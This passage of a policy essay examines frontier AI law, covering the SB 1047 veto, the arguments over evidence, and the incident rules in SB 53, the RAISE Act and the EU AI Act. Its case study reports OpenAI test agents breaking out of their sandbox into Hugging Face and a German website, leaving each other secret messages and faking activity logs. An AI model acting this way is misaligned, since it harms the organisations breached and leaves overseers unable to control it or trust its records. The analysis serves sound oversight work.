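In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected most specifically to the bill's thresholds. He wrote that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used the system in a high-risk setting.

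In a press release, Wiener replied that the governor was accusing the bill of both going too far and not going far enough. The two complaints are compatible, because a badly chosen threshold can cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Timing is a bigger problem for Newsom's position. He wanted to judge a system by its actual risks, but several of the bill's duties began before training, when there is no model to test. The planned amount of computation is one of the few relevant things a developer knows at that stage.

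Newsom wrote that a California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and that SB 1047 lacked an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a disaster before acting, and he supported safety protocols and enforceable penalties. Wiener called it absurd to say that his bill had no empirical basis.

The analysis Newsom wanted was scarce at the time. METR did not publish its time-horizon trend until six months after the veto. Newsom also said the US AI Safety Institute was developing evidence-based guidance. The institute, now called CAISI, has since stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. A state that relies on a federal agency for evidence can lose that evidence when federal priorities change.

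### The case for gathering evidence first

Five days before the veto, seventeen researchers had published a more careful version of the argument about evidence. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) argues that a major law may do more harm than good if legislators do not understand the risk it addresses, so "highly committal" policy needs strong evidence. The paper does not define that phrase, which most naturally means rules that are expensive to follow or hard to undo. On that reading, the premise fits well with Collingridge's advice to prefer reversible decisions.

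Bommasani and colleagues next argue that the evidence is thin. They want researchers to measure marginal risk, which is the risk that AI adds beyond that of existing technologies such as search engines. Uplift trials measure this directly, but OpenAI's small trial with GPT-4 was inconclusive. They also see no solid evidence for the compute thresholds that American and European policymakers chose.

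They conclude that governments should build up evidence before committing themselves. They recommend funding research on a wide range of risks, making developers more transparent, and setting up an early-warning system that combines laboratory tests with reports of real misuse. Meanwhile, researchers and policymakers would agree on a blueprint that matches possible findings to policy responses. People who disagree about how likely a danger is might still agree on what to do if it appears.

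In 2025 the same seventeen researchers, with three new co-authors, added that fields differ in what they accept as evidence. Health policy relies heavily on trials and observational data, while economic policy also uses theory and forecasts. This variation weakens any demand for proof of actual harm. The researchers also acknowledged that industries have used calls for evidence to justify inaction.

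Some people suspected the same in California. In 2024 Transformer noted a sudden increase in calls for "evidence-based policy", many of them from critics of SB 1047 who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe. That is a reason to examine how people use the argument, but it does not refute the argument's premises.

### Missing evidence as a reason to regulate

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accept that policy needs evidence but argue that a government that waits for it may never get it, because companies control much of the relevant information and can choose what to disclose. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. Anthropic's redactions to METR's review are a stronger example.

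Companies may also avoid creating evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses against writing down dangers, because the documents could help an opponent in court. If the law required every developer to document risks, documenting them would no longer put a cautious company at a disadvantage.

Some risks are also hard to study, so a lack of studies is weak evidence about their size. Researchers can easily check whether a model makes openly hostile statements about a group of people, but subtler biases are harder to find. Rare disasters are even harder to study. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Nine launches without a loss are compatible with a loss rate as high as 28%, by the formula used earlier for failed hacking attempts.

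The central distinction in *Pitfalls* is between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a ban. It is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule produces the missing information. Casper and colleagues would require developers to document or report:

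- each frontier model, by registering it with the government even if they do not plan to release it
- its intended uses and behaviour, and basic facts such as its scale
- their own assessment of its risks
- an independent assessment, including how much access the assessors had
- their plans for reducing the risks
- how people use the model after release, and with what effects
- their security measures, in outline
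- their computing resources, including where these are and how they use them
- any procedures for shutting the model down
- substantial incidents, promptly

The public would get redacted versions of a developer's documents, the authorities would get full versions, and courts could compare the documents with those of the developer's competitors. The remaining proposals are government institutes, labels on AI-generated content and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 Casper and colleagues judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine of their fifteen measures, while Britain and the United States had each adopted only one, a government institute.

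They also accuse the earlier group of failing to disclose conflicts of interest. Five of its seventeen members had commercial affiliations that the article did not list, including a vice president at Meta and co-founders of several AI companies. A later note said that some authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name them. The article should have disclosed these affiliations, but they do not show that its argument is wrong. One of the five, Fei-Fei Li, later co-led a report for Newsom that recommended more disclosure by AI companies.

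Regulators may also get less evidence from industry than people worried about corporate influence would expect. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 potential federal AI regulations and requests for information. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters. Universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited significantly more research and legal sources. This is evidence against the idea that companies use public comments to overwhelm regulators with technical material. It reveals little about selective disclosure, because counting citations cannot detect internal test results that a company leaves out.

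### Where the two sides agree

After the veto, Newsom asked Li and two other experts to help the state find a better approach. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published the result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025. They took no position on any particular bill, but their recommendations have a lot in common with both SB 1047 and the proposals in *Pitfalls*.

| Measure | SB 1047 | Casper and colleagues | California report |
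| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | Publish a redacted safety plan | Redacted documents for the public, full ones for authorities | Publish information on safety, security, testing, data and use |
| Outside assessment | Annual audit | Independent risk assessment | Independent assessment, with legal protection for researchers |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected and given incentives | Protected, perhaps for more than reports of illegal acts |
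| Incidents | Developers report within 72 hours | Developers report promptly | Developers must report and users may |
| Thresholds | Computation and cost, with yearly updates to the amount of computation | Computation or cost, at least for process rules | Computation only as a first filter, with measures that can change |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | Not proposed | No recommendation |

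Because of this overlap, the main dispute over SB 1047 is the ban on release. A legislature could have passed most of the other measures without settling how dangerous AI is.

The California working group also explains why existing arrangements do not produce enough evidence. In a 2024 transparency index, major developers scored an average of 31% for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15% for disclosing their models' effects in use. Many companies' terms of service prohibit the tests outside researchers would need to find safety flaws. Whistleblower laws often protect only people who report illegal acts, so an employee who reveals that a company broke its own safety policy may have no protection.

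The working group suggests that adverse-event reporting, which collects reports of harm after release, start with a narrow list of harms so that important cases do not get lost. It warns that a legal duty to report may not be enough, since compliance has been low even in some mandatory systems in other fields.

The two sides differ more over thresholds. Casper and colleagues think a crude threshold is acceptable for process rules, because the worst likely result is unnecessary paperwork. That is a fair point about companies covered by mistake, but it overlooks the dangerous models that a threshold misses. The working group prefers to match the measure to the law's purpose, such as using test results for a law about misuse. But test results are available only after training, and effects on society can be measured only after release. A law that needs to apply earlier will probably have to start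 with a threshold based on computation and add other measures later.

By June 2025 there was also more evidence of danger than when Newsom vetoed the bill. The working group cites a finding that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists. It also notes that Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because the company could not rule out that the model needed them. Much of this evidence came from the companies' own reports, which supports the case for both disclosure and outside checks. The later laboratory trial included both models and found no significant benefit for novices on its main measure. Published test results can therefore give reason for concern without showing how much a model adds to the risk.

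### Do the lessons of tobacco and oil apply?

Both *Pitfalls* and the California report use the tobacco and fossil fuel industries to show what can happen when companies control the evidence. Robust research linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but the companies publicly emphasised uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a mild warning on cigarette packets. A 1998 settlement required the companies to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the next 25 years.

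Oil companies also knew more than they told the public. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute predicted that carbon dioxide levels could rise by 25% by 2000, possibly melting ice caps and raising sea levels. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the risk.

AI companies most resemble tobacco and oil companies in that they know things about their products that outsiders cannot easily find out, and have commercial reasons to keep some of them private. The comparison is weaker when it comes to the state of scientific knowledge. Independent researchers had already measured the harm from smoking by counting deaths, and climate scientists could rely on well-tested physics. Nobody has a comparable theory that predicts whether an AI model will cause a catastrophe, so some of the uncertainty about AI would remain even if companies disclosed everything they know.

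The working group says it is not suggesting that AI companies have the same motives as the companies in its examples. Some commenters on its draft pointed out that AI companies publish safety reports and invite outside testing. They also sometimes advertise the dangers of their own models, which tobacco companies did not do. But a company can publish some risks while hiding others, as the difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report suggests.

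Both works also use cases in which the danger turned out to be real. To learn how often it is wise to act early, a government would also need to study false alarms and rules that did more harm than good. The historical cases are good evidence that demands for proof can be a delaying tactic, but they cannot show how often such demands are mistaken.

The history of the early internet suggests that evidence may not lead to action even when nobody hides it. Researchers were documenting computer crimes and security weaknesses by 1976. In 1988 a graduate student's program spread out of control and reached between 5% and 10% of all connected computers within a day. The government prosecuted him, but the underlying weaknesses persisted and became harder to fix as the network grew. A law that produces evidence therefore also needs someone with the duty and the power to act on it.

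### Is a disclosure duty cheap and easy to reverse?

The agreement on disclosure rests largely on the belief that it costs little and commits a government to little. It probably does cost little for a large developer that only has to publish what it already writes. California later passed a disclosure law, SB 53, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that developers whose existing model reports contain the information it requires would meet that requirement.

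Another law firm, ZwillGen, is more concerned, warning that some developers may have to overhaul their policies and that misleading statements can now bring civil liability. Law firms that sell compliance advice have a reason to stress the burden, but writing an accurate disclosure does take more care than writing a voluntary blog post.

Estimates of the total cost are poor. The American Enterprise Institute's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* used three chatbots, acting as compliance officers, to estimate the hours that new rules, including a federal AI rule, would require. Their estimates were consistently much higher than the official figures. Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence of what companies would spend, though the official figures may well be too low.

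If compliance took ten people who each cost $300,000 a year, the total would be $3 million a year, or 3% of the computing cost of the cheapest model that SB 1047 would have covered. The same staff could be a serious burden for a small company, so exempting small developers matters more than the exact cost of compliance.

Producing and checking new evidence, as in the laboratory trial with novices and METR's review of Anthropic, costs much more than publishing existing documents. Governments also have to pay staff to read the reports they require, since unread reports would be of little use to them. The working group cites an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory cyber-incident reports will cost the US government billions of dollars over ten years, though it expects the benefits to be far larger.

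The First Amendment creates a further difficulty because it limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial". The amount of computation used in training fits this description, but a company's judgement of how likely its model is to cause a disaster may not, although it could be more useful to a regulator.

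If a legislature repeals a disclosure law, companies can stop filing reports, but they cannot take back a trade secret or security weakness they have already published. Redactions reduce this danger, and full reports to a regulator with good security can preserve much of the value of disclosure. Publishing only a safe summary would be easier but would leave outsiders with little to check.

A weak disclosure rule can also become hard to replace. In the tobacco case, weak federal regulation overrode stronger state efforts, and the mild warning on packets may have reduced the pressure for anything better. AI companies worry instead that reports will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if policymakers found the information persuasive. That is a good reply to the claim that disclosure makes regulation inevitable, but it will not reassure a company that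 expects the reports to persuade policymakers.

A disclosure requirement is much easier to undo than some developer decisions, such as publishing a model's weights. If decisions that are hard to reverse need strong evidence, as Bommasani and colleagues argue for policy, the same standard should apply to releasing weights, and the developer should have to show that the risk is acceptable. SB 1047's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk moved in that direction. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026), relies mainly on disclosure instead.

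## Mandatory reporting in California, New York and the European Union

SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish and follow their own rules for managing catastrophic risks, and to report the most serious incidents to the state. It does not ban the release of dangerous models or require audits. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, describes it as a way to ease the evidence dilemma, because legislators can use companies' disclosures to write better rules later. That works only if the reports cover the events that matter and reach people who can learn from them.

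New York's RAISE Act follows California's model. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to reduce the risks of their most capable models as well as report on them. The comparison below draws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* and the EU's texts.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
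| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 training operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25, or any the European Commission designates |
| Developers covered | All with such a model, but most duties start at $500 million in annual revenue | Same | All that put such a model on the EU market |
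| At release | Public report, with summaries of risk assessments | Similar public report | Full risk report to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours in urgent cases | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Internal use | Confidential risk summaries, normally every three months | Quarterly risk summaries | No separate filing for models that stay internal |
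| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who handle the most serious risks | General state law | EU whistleblower directive |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. It sets detailed deadlines for reporting serious incidents, while the Act itself only requires developers to report them "without undue delay". Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but did not propose changing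 the dates for general-purpose models.

### Companies write the rules they must follow

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards they then apply, how they use outside assessors and how they manage risks from internal use. The law does not define an acceptable level of risk, so a developer that sets itself undemanding rules can comply easily.

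California's law improves on voluntary policies by letting the state fine companies that break their own. The penalty section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), applies to large developers that ignore their framework, withhold required documents, fail to report incidents or make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development in certain circumstances, according to a Future of Life Institute assessment cited in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

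A release to selected partners counts as deployment under SB 53, so a company cannot avoid the public report by not releasing a model to the general public. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

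California's fines are small for companies of this size. A single fine is at most 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest "large" developer. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the most it could be is $1 million, or 0.005%, while the EU's maximum would be $600 million. Publicity and the risk of lawsuits over misleading statements probably give California's law more force than the fines do.

### Would the Hugging Face breach count?

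The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 was the kind of event that a reader might expect an AI incident law to cover. SB 53 recognises four types of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. "Catastrophic" means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage.
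- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not apply during an evaluation designed to elicit such deception.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told legislators on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. That is clearly right for the first three types, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion.

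The fourth is less clear. The law excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, although KQED reported that the exclusion covers this kind of evaluation. Mission Local reported that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, so one could argue that they deceived OpenAI outside any test of deception. The deception would also have to show "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase that SB 53 does not explain. The developer is the first to judge whether it did, and has an interest in deciding that it did not.

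New York's law was not yet in force. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 might have covered a similar breach, because it counted events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm (Mondaq, *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*). But an amendment signed in March 2026 brought several key definitions closer to California's (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*). A repeat of the breach in 2027 would therefore probably not count in New York either.

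The EU rules are the most likely to cover the attack. The Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, a category that includes cyberattacks. The rules may not apply to most of the attack, because it came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell, and the AI Act governs models on the EU market. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released publicly the day before the attack began, also took part. The Commission could not yet have imposed a fine, because its power to do so started in August.

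The deadlines in the next table run from 20 July, when OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test.

| | California | New York, had the law been in force | EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would the breach count? | No, according to the state | Probably not | Probably, if only because of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Who would receive a report? | Office of Emergency Services | The state's new AI office | The AI Office |
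| Deadline, if it counted | 4 August | 23 July | 25 July |
| Would the report be public? | No, though anonymised information may appear in a yearly summary | No, though the office will publish yearly reports | No |

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and OpenAI did so on 21 July, before any of these deadlines, so mandatory reporting would have added little speed in this case. It could matter much more when no victim speaks up. AI companies have often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers found them, as Reuters reported in *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. For example, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, and the public learned of it months later from the press.

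### A deadline that starts when somebody notices

Under all three laws, the reporting deadline is counted from when the developer discovers or confirms an incident. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet in May, almost two months before the company understood what was happening. A 72-hour deadline would not have produced an earlier report than a 15-day one, because the company was slow to notice the incident.

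On 22 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The request surprised people because OpenAI had fought SB 1047. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* notes that in its 2025 letter to Newsom, the company complained about fragmented rules without naming SB 53, so its position on that law had changed less than the headlines implied.

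A duty to monitor would have been more useful in July than a shorter deadline. But a company could detect another Hugging Face breach within the hour and still have no duty to tell the state, unless the legislature also widened the definition of a critical safety incident. The simplest change would be to require companies to report any unauthorised intrusion by a model into an outside organisation's systems, even if no one is injured and whatever the purpose of the test.

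Senator Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. According to an official analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers narrowed SB 53 late in the process by limiting some types of incident to those causing actual harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made risk assessments for internal models confidential. A narrow list of reportable incidents keeps important reports from getting lost, but the state learns of a dangerous failure only after someone has been hurt, unless the model's deception is itself alarming enough to require a report.

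The confidential summaries of internal risks could fill part of the gap, because a company might describe a breakout in one even if the incident rules did not require it. But a large developer has to summarise only its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and it may propose a "reasonable" schedule other than every three months. A summary sent in October would have been too late to help anyone respond to an attack in July.

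### What California knows so far

The public cannot tell whether any developer has filed an incident report under SB 53, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services is due to send the legislature its first yearly report on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The yearly report will contain anonymised and aggregated information. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

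SB 53 provides no routine way to find out whether companies comply. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects that enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. All three have helped expose corporate misconduct before, but they don't provide a check on companies that have attracted no attention.

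Whistleblowers are probably the most valuable of the three, because they can see what a company leaves out of its reports. SB 53 forbids retaliation against protected employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, explains that the law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not protect contractors, outside auditors or most other staff. For example, an engineer who maintains the test servers might be the first to see an agent escape but have no protection for reporting it.

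*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this narrowing to late amendments. California's general employment law still protects other employees, but mainly when they report illegal acts. The EU directive is broader in that it also protects contractors. New York relies on a general statute that covers dangers to public health and safety.

In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors will have to register with the state, and some can earn a government credential. They may not audit their own earlier work or a company in which they have a financial interest. Developers do not have to hire an auditor. Days later, Newsom ordered officials to speed up the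 scheme and asked an expert group how to strengthen the state's existing safety laws, including whether to place credentialed evaluators inside frontier AI companies. Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory from 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

### Who reads the reports?

In California, developers report to an emergency management agency, which is used to handling confidential warnings but has little experience judging AI risk assessments. It has at least some expertise, since one member of the Carnegie writing group now works there. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that companies may file quarterly summaries as a formality even when nothing has changed, and that these could obscure important information unless the agency analyses them. If five large developers each file every quarter, the agency will receive twenty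 summaries a year, which it could read in full. Recognising what a summary omits is harder, and requires staff who know how companies test models and have the authority to ask follow-up questions.

New York has built more capacity for this before its law takes effect. DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, will oversee large developers, which must register with it by 1 January 2027. A new centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate AI systems independently and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. The $55 million is more than five times CAISI's annual budget, though it may have to last several years. The New York attorney general has also announced a unit to enforce AI laws.

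Even a well-staffed agency can add little to scientific knowledge if it must keep the reports it receives secret. When OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched its own records and found three incidents it had missed. A confidential report to California's government would not have prompted that search, shown other developers that shared software services are a way out of a sandbox, or allowed outside researchers to design tests for the behaviour.

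There are good reasons to keep some details secret, especially unrepaired security flaws, but there is usually less need for secrecy once the victim is safe. The office could publish an anonymised technical account of each incident within, say, 60 days, without the exploitable details. A yearly summary may report an incident up to a year late, and the time horizons METR measures currently grow about tenfold in a year.

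### Subpoenas after the fact

California seems to have learned most of what it knows about OpenAI's incidents through an investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company on 16 November 2026, nearly four months after it disclosed the Hugging Face breach. According to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this was more than the company had disclosed publicly.

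In an investigation, prosecutors can ask what a company knew, when it knew it and why it continued, and they are not limited to the four types of incident in SB 53. After the breach, OpenAI let in outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research. They had agreed not to judge the company's response, Mission Local reported, and studied only 18 days of activity.

But an investigation quickly becomes adversarial. The complaint describes OpenAI's answers to subpoenas as a "smattering" of public information, along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI told NPR that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and said it had shared information constructively. The complaint is one side's account, and no court has tested it yet. The figure of 80 is also hard to interpret without knowing what counts as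 losing control. It could include agents that merely visited a website they should not have.

The lawsuit's caption cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its safeguards and ignoring its own policies. The second accusation overlaps with SB 53, which lets the attorney general penalise a large developer for breaking its published framework. The older laws offer remedies that SB 53 lacks, such as the court order Bonta is seeking to make OpenAI test its models safely.

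The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, has used its powers in a similar way. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported in October that the agency had sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, in an inquiry that began that summer. Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies, according to Axios. The FTC did not need a new AI law because it can already investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, regardless of how much computation a company used to train a model.

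Subpoenas work best for reconstructing a known failure in detail and are a poor way to discover unknown ones, since an agency has to suspect something before it asks. A company that expects a lawsuit is also likely to have lawyers review every answer. Anthropic said the FTC inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to how it designs models. Routine reports avoid some of this cost because everyone knows in advance what to record. They also give investigators a starting list of incidents, which Bonta's office had to extract from OpenAI.

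### When a leading model is not legally a frontier model

SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold also used in SB 1047. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year were below this threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training computation had typically been too high.

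If Kaplan counted computation as the law does, most of that year's Claude models are not legally frontier models in California. Anthropic would not have to publish risk assessments when it released them, and SB 53 would encourage but not require it to report a disaster caused by one of them. The law still covers the company if it has trained, or begun to train, even one model above the threshold, which is possible because Kaplan said only "most". But the company's framework and reports need only deal with models above the threshold.

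The immediate loss of information is small, because Anthropic publishes long safety reports on its models anyway. But the California Legislature passed SB 53 partly because voluntary reporting was inconsistent across companies, and a less open developer could use the same efficient methods and lawfully publish nothing. The threshold could also undermine reform of the incident rules. Even if California made every break-in reportable, a developer would have no duty to report an attack on a hospital network by a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations.

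Regulators also differ in which computation they count. California and New York include the original training run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts) and other major modifications. The EU's guidance also includes the generation of synthetic data, meaning text or other material that one model produces to train another. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10^25 operations on the original run, 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 on generating synthetic data. The total is 9 × 10^25 without the synthetic data, just below California's threshold, and 1.1 × 10^26 with it, just above.

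The model in this example is far above the EU's threshold of 10^25 on either count. Kaplan's statement is therefore much less of a problem for the EU, though it does not show that every Claude model exceeds 10^25. The EU presumes that a model above the threshold poses "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or number of users.

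Lowering the threshold will not solve the problem for long if developers keep finding more efficient methods. Suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If it starts at 3 × 10^26 operations, it would be 10^26 after one year, and California's law would no longer cover a new model with that capability. After three years it would be 1.1 × 10^25, and soon after that it would fall below the EU threshold. The model would be just as dangerous, and many more companies could afford to build it.

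Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, can also keep a model below the threshold. The original RAISE Act covered a distilled model if the developer had spent at least $5 million making it. The March amendment replaced New York's thresholds with California's, which include no rule for distilled models.

### Choosing a different trigger

Compute thresholds survive mainly because they can apply before training. For the other possible triggers, the information comes at different times:

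| Trigger | When regulators can apply it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training computation | Before training | Misses efficient and distilled models |
| Developer's revenue or research spending | Before training | Misses new or small companies |
| Test results | Once there is a model to test | Needs current tests, and models may underperform |
| Number of users | After release | Misses models used only internally |
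| A specified event, such as a break-in | After the event | Depends on someone noticing |

Lawmakers could set different triggers for different duties. A compute threshold is least necessary for incident reporting, because that duty applies only after an event has shown that the model can do damage. Requiring every developer above a certain size to report intrusions by its models would be simple and hard to avoid. The duty to publish a safety framework could depend on a company's revenue or research spending, so that companies could not escape it by training more efficiently. Spending is the better measure, since a start-up can raise billions of dollars from investors before it reaches the $500 million in revenue that makes it a "large" developer.

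Test results are a suitable trigger for duties that apply when a model is released, as the working group of Bommasani and colleagues suggested for laws about misuse. A model that performs about as well as the best public models on agreed tests could need a full risk report, however much computation was used to train it. This standard would rise as the best models improved, so older capabilities would eventually stop triggering a report even if they remained dangerous. A few fixed tests, for example of hacking ability, would prevent that, but someone would have to keep them hard enough.

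Lowering California's threshold to 10^25 would be a reasonable stopgap. Smaller companies would still avoid most of the work, because developers with revenue below $500 million only have to report critical incidents and publish basic facts such as a model's intended uses. California could also require large developers to disclose how much computation they used for each major release. Outsiders' estimates for Claude were typically too high, so a regulator relying on them could easily have assumed that SB 53 covered models that it did not. The state's Department of Technology has to recommend updates to the definitions each year, but only the legislature can change them.

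### Duplicate filings and the federal challenge

Developers mainly object that each state adds another set of rules. In 2027, a developer could have to report the same serious incident within 72 hours in New York, five days in the EU and 15 days in California, under different definitions of what must be reported. Illinois will also require audits. When Newsom signed SB 53, the lobbying group Chamber of Progress warned that the law could discourage start-ups, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that it could help the largest companies consolidate their power, according to Jacobs in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*.

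The objection that reporting laws burden start-ups is weak where the laws reserve most duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Duplication is a fairer complaint, although companies can reuse much of the work. California accepts existing model reports, and New York uses the same revenue and computation thresholds as California. A company could prepare one incident report for the earliest deadline and send it to all three authorities. According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York's office may also accept federal rules as an alternative to its own for incident reporting. The authorities could save companies more work by agreeing on one form and one set of definitions, provided these were not the narrowest.

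The Trump administration wants to replace the state laws with a lighter national standard. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct such a standard. According to Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety*, the order created a Justice Department task force to sue states on the grounds that their laws interfere with interstate commerce or violate the First Amendment, and threatened to withhold federal money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs either a court ruling or an act of Congress.

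Thirty-six attorneys general from both parties opposed a plan to override state AI laws through the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that leading AI executives met Trump in September 2026 and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation.

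A national law could be an improvement if it required public reports of break-ins and covered efficient models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among states and other governments on published safety frameworks, which Congress could build on. But if Congress overrode the state laws without creating its own reporting duty, American authorities would again depend mostly on voluntary disclosure and subpoenas issued after something had gone wrong.

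## International scientific assessments: the AI Safety Report and the UN panel

Most governments will never read the reports filed in California or Brussels, each of which covers one company's models or one incident, and many have no testing institute. They depend more on international assessments, in which experts review the published research and judge what it supports. The two main ones are the International AI Safety Report, now in its second edition, and the work of a scientific panel that the United Nations created in 2025.

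### Who writes the Safety Report

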